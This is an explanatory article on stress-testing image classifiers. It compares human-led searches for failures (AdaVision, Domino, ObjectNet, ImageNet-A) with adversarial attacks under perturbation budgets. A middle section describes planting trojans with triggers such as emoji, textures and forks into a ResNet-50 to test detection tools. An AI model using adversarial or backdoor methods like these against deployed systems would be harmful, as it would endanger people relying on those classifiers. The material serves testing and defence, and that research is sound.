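# Stress Testing Image Classifiers by Hand and by Adversarial Attack: Methods, Limits and the Fixes They Support

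## What the two kinds of test are and what each is asked to show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, or a score for each label on the list. Phones use classifiers to sort photographs, and driver-assistance systems need something similar to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign. Developers usually judge a classifier by running it on several thousand pictures it wasn't trained on and counting the correct labels. Stress testers suspect that this count misses something, so they look for failures on purpose.

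Suppose a classifier for road signs gets 99% of its test photographs right. One way to make it fail is to send a person out to look for awkward signs, such as ones half covered in snow, bent by a lorry or hung upside down. This is human-led testing, in which people choose, find, photograph or describe new images to make a classifier fail. Another way is to take an ordinary photograph of a stop sign and let an algorithm compute a faint pattern of brightness changes that changes the classifier's label to "speed limit", while a person still sees a stop sign. The altered picture is an adversarial example, and the algorithm is an attack.

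The snow is a real case. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, gave volunteers a search tool, AdaVision, with which some of them found that Google's Cloud Vision missed stop signs partly hidden by snow. (Strictly speaking, they were testing an object detector, which has to locate things in a picture as well as name them.)

### From pixels to a label

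A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value at each pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A neural network, the usual kind of classifier today, passes these values through many layers of simple arithmetic and ends with one score $z_i$ for each label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

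$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image scores of 5 for "stop sign", 3 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". Softmax converts these invented scores to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the program outputs "stop sign". If a change to the pixels lowers the top score by 1.1 and raises the next by 1.1, the label becomes "speed limit", even though the change may not be visible in the picture. A high softmax value doesn't mean that the label is safe. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes small, deliberately worst-case changes that produce wrong answers with high confidence.

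Most of the research uses two collections of labelled pictures, of which CIFAR-10 is the smaller. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten non-overlapping classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, its makers developed it in 2009 to evaluate programs that generate images. It later became a standard test for classifiers. None of its classes is a road sign, so results on CIFAR-10 apply to road signs only by analogy.

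ImageNet is far larger, with over 14 million photographs. Scores reported "on ImageNet" nearly always refer to a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, used for an annual competition. Each classifier in the competition could offer five labels per picture, and the top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

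### Who decides the right answer

Gao and colleagues define a test as an image together with the behaviour the tester expects of the model. The test fails when the output does not match that expectation, and different testers expect different things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that every photograph in the ImageNet competition has exactly one official label, whatever else it shows. The volunteers using AdaVision were told to accept the name of any object in the picture. So a classifier that answers "dining table" for a photograph officially labelled "banana" can fail the benchmark and pass with a volunteer.

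This is also why claims that a classifier has beaten people on ImageNet need care. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with a top-5 error of 4.94%, just under the 5.1% the competition's organisers estimated for a person on 1,500 test images. People made errors mainly because they struggled with fine distinctions (the list includes 120 breeds of dog) or did not know that a class was on the list. Neither weakness has much to do with recognising a stop sign, and the paper concludes that the result does not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

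In an adversarial attack, the altered image keeps the correct label of the original photograph, so a photograph of a stop sign is still labeled a stop sign after the change. Researchers rarely ask people to confirm this. Instead, they limit the size of the change and assume that no person would label the image differently within that limit.

That seems reasonable for tiny changes, but it leaves open whether a classifier that withstands them divides images into classes as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of attack-resistant ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images designed to make it disagree with another model, each of four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better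 than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Because the images were designed to produce disagreement, these results don't give an error rate for ordinary photographs, and the same classifiers beat chance on images designed around other pairs. Still, it seems that a classifier can keep its labels steady under small changes without agreeing with people about what the labels should be.

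### Budgets, attackers and weather

The cap on the size of the change is the perturbation budget, ε. The usual rule is that no single brightness value may move by more than ε:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one. The common choice of ε is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. At 8/255, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some studies instead cap the overall straight-line distance between the two images, which allows a larger change at a few pixels if the rest barely change.

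Setting a budget makes it possible to report two accuracies side by side. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a stated attack within a stated budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, that were trained to resist attack. The most robust had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, so for about 18 in every 100 test images the attack found a permitted change that turned a right answer into a wrong one. Thirty ImageNet classifiers averaged 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust at 4/255. Comparing the robust figures across the two datasets means little, even though the ImageNet figure is lower at half the budget, because the tasks differ so much.

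The budget is one part of a threat model, which states the assumptions about what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows about the classifier. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) defines such a model by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained classifier and can calculate how each pixel affects each score. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) calls this white-box access, which is now the standard term. An attacker with black-box access can only submit pictures and see the output. Biggio and colleagues also describe a middle case, in which the attacker knows the type of classifier but not the trained model, collects similar data, trains a substitute and attacks that. Few real attackers would have white-box access to a car's vision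 system, but the developer does and can use it to find out how badly the system could fail.

Human-led testing needs only black-box access. Unlike an attacker, a natural condition such as snow has no goal or knowledge to specify, so the relevant concept is distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given later. An introductory brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a network trained on black-and-white photographs of cats and dogs will probably work on colour ones, but that people cannot always guess which inputs will be too unlike its training data. Tekeste and colleagues use "robustness" only for resistance to a malicious adversary, not to natural shifts, so a classifier that is robust in their sense may be no better than any other in bad weather.

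Overall accuracy can hide a weakness to weather almost completely. Suppose that one sign in 200 is under snow and that the road-sign classifier gets 40% of those wrong. The snowy signs then account for errors on 0.2% of all signs, which fits comfortably inside an accuracy of 99%. What a human tester hopes to find is a failure group, a set of images that share a describable feature and on which the classifier errs far more often than usual:

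$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{image in group}) \gg P(\text{error})$$

### Where the methods came from

Attacks on learned classifiers began with spam. Tekeste and colleagues trace them to the mid-2000s, when researchers got junk mail past filters by slightly rewording it. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues presented a general method of attack and tried it on handwritten digits and on a detector of malicious PDF files. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that hardly perceptible changes could make image networks fail, and introduced the term "adversarial examples". Accuracy on digits was still about half under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but fell to zero under much fainter computed changes. Human-led testing comes from behavioural testing in software engineering, which checks what a program does with its inputs without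 looking inside. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted it to language models in *Beyond Accuracy*, arguing that accuracy on held-out data often overstates performance. One of their tests swaps a place name in a message to an airline and checks that the model's reading of the writer's mood stays the same. An adversarial example is a failed test of much the same sort, except that an algorithm chooses the change. Ribeiro and other researchers applied the approach to images with AdaVision.

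### Test, diagnose, retrain, retest

Developers want to fix the failures they find, so they usually use each method in a cycle: they test the classifier, work out what the failures have in common, retrain the classifier, and test it again.

The methods differ most in diagnosis. A test by hand can show that a classifier fails on stop signs under snow, so the developer knows which photographs to collect. In an adversarial example, the pattern that flipped the label means nothing to a person, so the usual remedy is adversarial training, which means retraining in bulk on adversarial examples computed afresh as the model learns. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, mixing a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. The error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard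 penalty alone.

A repaired model needs retesting because the repair can introduce new errors. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a language model that rated neutral statements about immigrants as negative. Retraining on the failed examples fixed this, but the model then often rated strongly worded sentences on the subject as neutral too. A road-sign classifier could similarly learn to label any red shape with a white top as a stop sign. The retest needs new images because, as Ribeiro and Lundberg point out, an example used for training no longer counts as a test. After an adversarial attack, retesting means running the attack again on the retrained model. The old adversarial examples exploited the old parameters, so their failure against the new ones proves little.

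### Finding failures and showing that they are rare

People use stress tests to find failures and to show that failures are rare or absent, which is much harder. In a 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot described this as the difference between testing and verification. Testing means running the system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving convincing reasons to believe that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including ones that nobody has tried. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing shows "the presence, not the absence of bugs". An engineer whose test finds $n$ failures knows that there are at least $n$, but would also like to know that there are at most $n$.

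An attack can show that a classifier fails on at least a certain share of the test pictures, but not that it fails on at most that share, because it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible alterations. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 settings, which allows around $10^{3780}$ versions of a single picture. A robust accuracy of 75.28% therefore means that at least 24.72% of the test pictures have a version within the budget that the classifier gets wrong, and a better attack might find more. Goodfellow and Papernot make the same general point, but in the same post they recommend their library of standard attacks on the ground that a high score against it "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". This is inconsistent with their own argument, which implies that a high score shows only that those attacks failed.

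They also ask which inputs an assurance should cover, and suggest that testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough for traditional applications, while security requires verification on crafted inputs. The first claim is hard to accept for a classifier that reads stop signs. The test set may lack images that occur naturally on a mountain road in January, and a misread sign could hurt someone even without an attacker.

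Verification has the same limitation. The methods the post describes prove that the label stays the same for every image within a small distance of one particular photograph. Such a proof is called a certificate. A certificate for a photograph of a clean sign doesn't cover the same sign half covered in snow, because the snow changes thousands of brightness values by far more than 8/255. Nor can anyone list all the photographs a car will ever take in order to certify each one.

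A search by hand can find failures, but it can't show how often they occur. Volunteers look where they expect trouble, so the share of failures among their pictures can be many times the share in real use, and a volunteer who finds none may have looked in the wrong places. A random sample of real use can be used to bound the error rate statistically, but neither a volunteer's search nor an adversarial attack provides such a sample.

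## Studies of people searching for a classifier's failures

A volunteer's search may be a good way to learn how a classifier fails, though it is a poor way to measure how often. The search is hard because a good classifier labels most photographs correctly. Someone who looks through random pictures of bananas will see a long run of right answers and learn very little. Researchers have built tools that help people look where failures are more likely, and have counted what people found with them. In a few experiments, they also planted the flaws themselves so that they could count what the search missed.

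### How AdaVision steers a search

AdaVision, the tool that found the snowy stop signs, organises a search by topic. A topic is a set of images that share a description, such as "stop sign" or "banana on kitchen countertop", and on which the tester expects the classifier to behave the same way. The tester types the description, and the tool fetches matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images from the web.

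The tool matches phrases with pictures using CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training brings the two lists closer together when the text describes the picture and pushes them apart when it doesn't. The embedding of "stop sign" therefore ends up near the embeddings of stop sign photographs, so the tool can find these photographs by fetching the nearest images.

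The classifier then labels the fetched pictures, and the tester marks a few of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. (A picture is off-topic if CLIP fetched it by mistake, or if nothing like it would turn up in the application the tester has in mind.) These marks shape the next search. The tool picks up to three pictures on the topic, preferring failures, and averages their embeddings with random weights into a single embedding $q_i$. It then blends this with the embedding $q_t$ of the tester's phrase:

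$$q = \frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)\,q_t + \sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)\,q_i}{\sin\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two embeddings, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The search follows the phrase when $\lambda$ is close to 1 and the look of the earlier failures when it is close to 0. If the angle is 60 degrees and $\lambda$ is one half, each embedding gets a weight of 0.577. If two of the stop signs a program missed in the first batch had snow on them, the second batch will probably contain more snow. By then the tester may have noticed enough to rename the topic.

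Two small auxiliary classifiers also learn from the tester's marks, retraining in less than a second after each round. They move likely failures to the top of the list and off-topic pictures to the bottom.

Most people find thinking of new topics the hard part, so AdaVision uses GPT-3, a language model, to suggest some. For example, the tool prompts GPT-3 for conditions in which a stop sign would be hard to see, or for unusual varieties of stop sign. It then adds the topics that have already produced many failures to the prompt and runs it again. Bad suggestions do little harm, because the tester can ignore them.

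Gao and colleagues use "bug" to mean a failure group, a topic on which the classifier fails far more often than usual. They don't give a numerical threshold for "far more often".

### What forty testers found

The user study had 40 participants from universities and companies, all of whom had taken at least a graduate-level course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Only 16 of them tested an image classifier. They used photographs of bananas and brooms to test ViT-H/14, a very large network that correctly classified about 90% of ImageNet's pictures in those two classes. Another 16 tested Google's object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and the other eight tested a program that writes captions.

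Each of the 40 participants did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with AdaVision and one with a plainer version of it, in random order and on different categories. The plain version also searched LAION-5B with CLIP and displayed the classifier's answers, but it searched by phrase alone, suggested no topics and didn't sort the results. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve found two or more bugs with it, compared with only one using the plain version. They also rated the work as easier with the full tool, at 3.05 on a five-point difficulty scale compared with 4.10.

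This comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much each aid contributed, because the plain version lacked all of them. A separate experiment tested the blended searches on their own. One of the researchers labelled the first 100 pictures that each kind of search returned for 12 broad topics. Blending found significantly more failures, but only after the search had come across a few to build on. Everyone in the study used CLIP, so the results don't show how the tool compares with a person who goes out with a camera.

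The bugs are the most convincing part of the study, as each comes with photographs that anyone can check. ViT-H/14 associates kitchen counters so strongly with microwaves that it labelled pictures of a counter with a banana on it and no microwave as "microwave". It made the same kind of error with witches' hats and cauldrons, and it often labelled lemons next to a cup of tea as "consomme". Gao and colleagues later retrained the classifier on pictures from topics like these.

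The number of bugs per person needs more caution. People moved on to a new topic once they had collected 8 to 10 failures, and the study counted a topic with that many failures as a bug. This count isn't a failure rate, because the tool is designed to show testers likely failures. With the full tool, 28 of the 40 people found at least one bug. The other 12 searched the same half-dozen categories and found none, so a developer who had relied on any one of them as the only tester would have received a clean report.

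### Letting a program sort the errors

A less laborious approach is to have a program group the mistakes that a classifier has already made on its test set. Domino, a program from 2022, does this with CLIP. It embeds the test pictures, clusters those that look alike and on which the classifier makes similar errors, and captions each cluster. If the captions are good, the developer gets a list of failure groups without anyone having to search for them.

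Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches on six ImageNet classes: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. Each method produced five topics per class. For each topic, they collected 50 matching photographs that the AdaVision testers had not seen and counted how often the classifier predicted an object that wasn't in the picture. They tried two versions of Domino, one that fills in caption templates and one that uses a captioning program. They repeated the measurement on ResNet-50, an older and weaker classifier.

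| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phrase, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with caption templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with a captioning program | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision topics failed between 2.2 and 3.9 times as often as Domino's. The ResNet-50 results are perhaps more impressive, because the testers found their topics on ViT-H/14 and never saw the weaker model, whereas Domino sorted each model's own errors. The failures also extended beyond LAION-5B. ViT-H/14 was wrong on 23.3% of photographs of the same topics from Google Image Search.

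The gap is hard to interpret, though. Of Domino's captions, 61.6% from the template version and 33.3% from the captioning version were nonsense ("a photo of skiing at sandal") or didn't mention the class. The averages in the table exclude these captions, which is reasonable because nobody can collect photographs of a meaningless phrase, but it means that the table describes only the remaining captions. On the AdaVision side, one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six classes, and a person who helped to build a tool may well get more out of it than a newcomer.

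Domino also had far fewer images to work with than the human testers, who could draw on five billion. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 photographs of each class, so a classifier with 90% accuracy makes about five mistakes on bananas, and Domino has to use those mistakes to divide the class into five groups. The comparison may therefore reflect the value of a larger pool of images as much as the value of having a person in the loop.

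Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines, which seems a little harsh. Generic photographs judged by the same rule as the topics are a better baseline than ViT-H/14's 11.5% error rate on ImageNet's own photographs, because that rate counts any departure from the official label as an error. Domino's groups failed about six times as often as the generic photographs, which is enough to meet the definition of a bug.

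Domino's weak point might be its captions rather than its clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested clusters without captions. They showed 15 participants 40 groups of pictures that Domino and a similar program, PlaneSpot, had formed from an object detector's results, and asked them to describe where the detector did badly. For comparison, participants also saw random samples of the detector's errors.

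The researchers then checked 180 of these descriptions on new photographs, which few earlier studies had done. They gathered up to 40 pictures that matched a description and computed the gap

$$\text{Gap} = \text{accuracy on the whole class} - \text{accuracy on the matching pictures}$$

A description counts as correct if the performance gap is larger than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, "stop signs in snow" would be correct only if the detection rate for snowy stop signs were more than 20 percentage points below the rate for stop signs in general.

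People were more likely to write a correct description after looking at a cluster of errors than after looking at random errors, but different people often described the same cluster differently. The number of pictures in a cluster that matched a person's description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct. Earlier researchers had treated similarity within a cluster as a sign that their programs worked, but 20 failures can all show snow even when the detector handles most other snowy pictures well. Gao and colleagues found the same problem with a clear caption from Domino, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", on which ViT-H/14 failed only 10% of the time.

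Mistakes of this kind cost money and can do harm. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company that wrongly concludes that its detector misses stop signs in snow. It might send cars to collect more winter photographs when the effort was needed elsewhere, and retraining on them might make the detector worse on other groups. A description drawn from a cluster is a hypothesis that needs testing on pictures that weren't used to form it. AdaVision does some of this testing during the search, because the tester sees new pictures after every change to the topic.

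None of this measures how many bugs the testers overlooked. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes that measurable by starting with a long, fixed list of sentences, each describing something an image might contain. A sentence counts as a failure description if the classifier's accuracy on the images that fit it is below the overall average by more than a set margin. A program that searches for failures is then scored on the share of these descriptions it retrieves. This is a sensible way to compare programs, but the score doesn't account for failures missing from the original list.

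### Flaws that the experimenters planted

The other way to learn what a search misses is to build a faulty classifier on purpose. The mild version uses lopsided training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, 22% of the pictures show a waterbird on water and only 1% show one on land, so a classifier trained on it learns to rely on the background. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, trained one that scored 81.4% overall and 40.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. Since the experimenters know which combinations are rare in the data, they can check whether an error-sorting program finds them.

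How well these programs do depends heavily on the data. Jiang and colleagues report the share of the ten pictures a program ranks highest for a group that really belong to a neglected combination. On Waterbirds, which has two kinds of bird and two backgrounds, Domino scored a perfect 1.0. On NICO++, which has six broad classes in six settings, it scored 0.27, and the best of the four programs compared reached only 0.62. Several flaws would be expected to be harder to sort out than one, and a classifier in real use presumably has more than one. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on synthetic pictures so that they would know all the blind spots, and they also list the number of blind spots among the factors that affect how well such programs do.

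Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted flaws more directly and again included people in the experiment. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on data in which they had tampered with a few pictures. For example, they pasted a smiley emoji into one in 3,000 pictures and changed the label to "bullfrog". The network learned the rule and labelled 95.8% of pictures with the emoji as bullfrogs. A planted rule like this is called a trojan, and the emoji is its trigger.

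The network received 12 trojans of three types. Four had a small pasted patch as their trigger. Four responded to a visual style, so that the network labeled a ladle redrawn in the texture of wood grain as a capuchin monkey. The last four responded to ordinary objects in the photograph. A fork, for example, made the network label the image "cicada" 30.8% of the time. These four are the most realistic, since a normal network also learns to associate forks with food labels. The trojans lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary benchmark would hardly have revealed them.

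Nine tools each took a target label, such as "bullfrog", and synthesised images that pushed the network towards that label, in the hope that the images would resemble the trigger. For each trojan, participants looked at ten of these images and picked the trigger from eight options. A thousand people took part: a hundred saw the output of each tool, and another hundred saw the output of all nine together.

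With the best single tool, people chose the right answer 49% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed, only about 42% recognised it. People did slightly better when they saw all the tools' images together, but the difference was not statistically significant, and no tool helped much with the four style triggers. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 more familiar programs that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier's decision. Even on pictures that contained the trigger, few of these clearly did better than a simple edge detector.

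The same network carried four more trojans, whose triggers the researchers kept secret and used in a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five teams that submitted guesses, two named all four triggers, two named three and one named only the spoon, for a total of 15 correct answers out of 20. One of the teams that found all four also set a new record on the original 12 trojans, though the style triggers remained hard to identify.

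Three out of four is less encouraging than it sounds because the contestants had help that no real tester would get. They knew that there were exactly four secret flaws and that each was triggered by a natural object. Their methods also started from the label that the trigger produced, whereas a tester who suspects nothing in particular would have to try all 1,000 labels. It seems more important that both teams with a perfect score compared the tampered network with a clean one. One team ranked concepts by how much more they affected the tampered network than the clean one, which put whatever the tampering had added at the top of the list. This comparison isn't possible for the kitchen-counter bug in ViT-H/14, because the bug came from ordinary training and there is no copy of the model without it.

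Casper and colleagues also caution that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so trojans may be much easier to find than natural bugs. If so, a tool that misses planted triggers is unlikely to do better on natural flaws, and success with planted triggers is only weak evidence that a tool can find natural flaws. However, they used only 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey, and they don't regard failure on their benchmark as strong evidence that a tool is worthless.

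Contests of this sort have since spread to other kinds of model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists two on image classifiers, from 2022 and 2023, and later ones on language models and time-series forecasting programs. The 2022 contest drew at most 18 teams for its detection task.

### Searches without a person

People are slow and get tired of looking at images, so several groups have tried to automate the whole search, including the step of forming a hypothesis about what might be wrong.

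Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, searched for a classifier's failures by generating pictures. Their program starts with a simple prompt, such as a realistic photograph of a fly, and has an image generator produce pictures until the classifier has made enough mistakes. A captioning model describes the misclassified pictures. The generator then makes new pictures from each description, and the program checks whether the classifier fails on these more often than on pictures from the original prompt. Finally, the program shortens the description as far as it can while keeping the higher failure rate.

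For a ResNet-50 classifier and pictures of flies, the program arrived at "it is on a flower". The failure rate rose from 0.48% to 4.11%, and the classifier mistook a fly for a bee about 500 times as often as before. For crayfish in a net, the failure rate rose from 0.93% to 6.31%, often because the classifier answered "chainlink fence". These increases are large relative to the baseline, but the rates are still low. The program needed 4.3 million generated crayfish to measure how rarely the classifier answered "chainlink fence" for a plain one. Gao and colleagues claim that their bugs have failure rates "orders of magnitude higher". That is an exaggeration for total failures on flies and crayfish, where their rates are between four and seven times as high, and the two studies count failures differently.

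Failures found with generated images may not occur with real photographs. To check, Wiles and colleagues used Google to find 30 photographs for each of four phrases. The classifier labelled two of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the ordinary flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets as fences, but none of the ordinary crayfish. These differences are in the expected direction, but the counts are very small. The generated images also differ from real ones. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 real crayfish. The classifier got 8% of ImageNet's fly photographs wrong but did far better on generated flies, which are therefore probably unusually typical.

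The program missed a much larger failure with Persian cats. It found that a green background raised the failure rate from 0.11% to 0.64%, but when the researchers tried snow themselves, the rate rose to 8.15%. A person who had noticed that the classifier was confusing cats with snow leopards might have thought of snow almost at once. The program's first batch of plain cats apparently didn't contain enough snow to suggest it. Wiles and colleagues say that their method can demonstrate failures but can't prove that there are none.

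A newer design uses a language model to propose the hypotheses. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a vision model and an object, such as a teddy bear, the agent proposes a feature of the picture that might influence the model's score. It then generates or edits pictures to vary that feature and records the scores. Once it has settled on an explanation, it tests it on two new sets of pictures, one with the feature and one without. If the scores don't differ as the explanation predicts, the agent starts again, using those results. In the teddy bear case, it first concluded that the model gave higher scores to bears in classrooms and similar settings. The new pictures then showed that the highest scores went to bears with a child playing with them. Most runs end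 after two to four rounds.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models that they built with planted dependencies of 18 kinds. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that detects some feature, and lowers the object detector's score if that feature is absent. The agent's explanations predicted the models' behaviour better after each round of checking, and better than those of similar programs that didn't check themselves. The agent did less well when the planted dependency ran against common associations, for instance when an apron detector responded only to aprons worn by men. The researchers suspect that the language model's own biases limit what it tries.

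Ten further models had two planted dependencies each. In five of them, both features had to be present for a high score. For example, a bench scored highly only if it was wooden and on a beach. The agent identified both features in four of these five. In the other five, either feature was enough, and the agent identified both in only one, probably because it stops too early. Once it has found that wooden benches score highly, its explanation passes its checks, and nothing prompts it to test whether benches on beaches score highly too. An agent of the same design without the self-checking step did not find both features in any of the ten models.

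People may well stop early for the same reason. The AdaVision testers had instructions to change topic after 8 to 10 failures, which partly protected them, but a developer who finds that snow explains the missed stop signs has good reason to start collecting pictures of snow instead of searching further.

The agent has also found dependencies that nobody planted. YOLOv8, an object detector that Li and colleagues tested for driving scenes, gives pedestrians higher scores when there is a crosswalk in the picture. A developer would want to know this because people also cross roads where there is no crosswalk. However, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a missed pedestrian, and the study doesn't report how many people the detector would miss.

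Planted flaws can be used to estimate how many real ones remain only if both kinds are equally easy to find, and the experiments give little reason to believe they are. Suppose a team hides ten flaws in a classifier, and its testers find five of them along with eight that nobody planted. If the assumption holds, the testers have found about half of the real flaws, and about eight remain. But the share of flaws that a search recovers can be four in five or one in five depending on how two features combine, and the tools that found forks and spoons hardly helped with wood grain. To correct for this, the team would need to know the mixture of real flaws in its classifier.

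## Test sets built by hand to be difficult

Two people who search the same classifier with AdaVision will look at different pictures, so their failure counts aren't comparable. A developer who wants to know whether a new classifier is better than the old one has to test both on the same images. Several research groups have built fixed sets of difficult images for this purpose. Each set has a rule for which images to include, and the meaning of a low score depends largely on that rule.

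### Photographs taken to order

ImageNet consists mostly of photographs that people chose to share online. People tend to photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a dining room, so a classifier can do well partly by learning what dining rooms look like. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to break such associations in *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph household objects in poses and places chosen at random.

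The pictures came from workers hired on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker picked an object they owned from a list of ten. A phone app then showed them which room and camera angle to use, along with a box with labelled faces, turned to one of 50 rotations. The worker posed the object to match the box and took the picture. Workers never saw an example of the object, because a picture of one teapot might have led them to choose similar teapots.

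5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. At about a minute and a half per photograph and ten dollars an hour, that comes to roughly $24,000 in wages. The researchers checked every picture and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. In 23% of submissions, workers who didn't own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The researchers threw these out because they are very easy to classify.

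Barbu and colleagues then tested six ImageNet classifiers, published between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 kinds of object that are also ImageNet classes. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports 18,574 photographs in these classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. Newer classifiers did better on both sets, but the gap between the sets stayed about the same. ResNet-152, one of the six, got 29% right. All six networks are old, so these scores don't show how well current models would do.

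Each photograph comes with a record of the room, rotation and camera angle the worker was given, so the researchers could look for the cause of the drop. For each kind of object, they ranked the rooms by how well ResNet-152 did in them, then averaged the results over all the objects. The best and worst rooms were about 15 points apart. Using the same procedure, they found gaps of about 15 points for camera angle and 20 for rotation, and they conclude that the three factors account for much of the drop.

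I̶t̶ is not clear that they do, because ranking noisy scores always produces a gap.

With around 41 photographs of each object per room and an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would put the best of four rooms more than ten percentage points ahead of the worst. The evidence for what causes the overall drop is therefore weaker than it looks, though the drop itself is well established.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, points out that many of the photographs contain several objects, while the classifiers had to label the whole scene. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) recommends labelling every object in each picture, so that any correct answer counts. This matters most for the comparison with people, because the seven annotators who scored about 95% were asked to name the objects present in the scene. Clutter probably doesn't explain the classifiers' whole drop in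 accuracy, because the drop was about as large when each classifier had five guesses.

### Photographs kept because a classifier failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a classifier to choose the pictures. Their set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They left out classes that are easy to confuse, so that any error would be serious, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle.

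To collect the dragonflies, for example, the researchers downloaded 81,413 pictures that users of iNaturalist, a website for wildlife sightings, had labelled as dragonflies. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture and deleted the picture if either network got any crop right, or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925. They then limited how often any one wrong label could appear, which cut the list to 1,452. They picked 80 clear pictures from these by hand.

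Most classifiers score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. The researchers estimated that the graduate students who built the set scored roughly 90%. The best result in the study was 28.2%, from DeiT-base, a vision transformer, which is a newer type of network.

The errors often involve the background, as with ViT-H/14 and the kitchen counters. Classifiers associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In successive pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed from "cliff" to "lynx" to "fox squirrel".

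A drop of 90 points is not a failure rate, since only about one dragonfly in a thousand made it into the set. The filter also makes comparisons between classifiers unfair. If classifier A does the filtering, the score of another classifier B is

$$P(\text{B is right} \mid \text{A is wrong})$$

which depends on how similar their errors are as well as on how good B is. Suppose two classifiers each get 10% of pictures wrong, but never the same pictures. On a set filtered with A, A scores 0% and B scores 100%. If B does the filtering, the ranking reverses, although the two are equally accurate.

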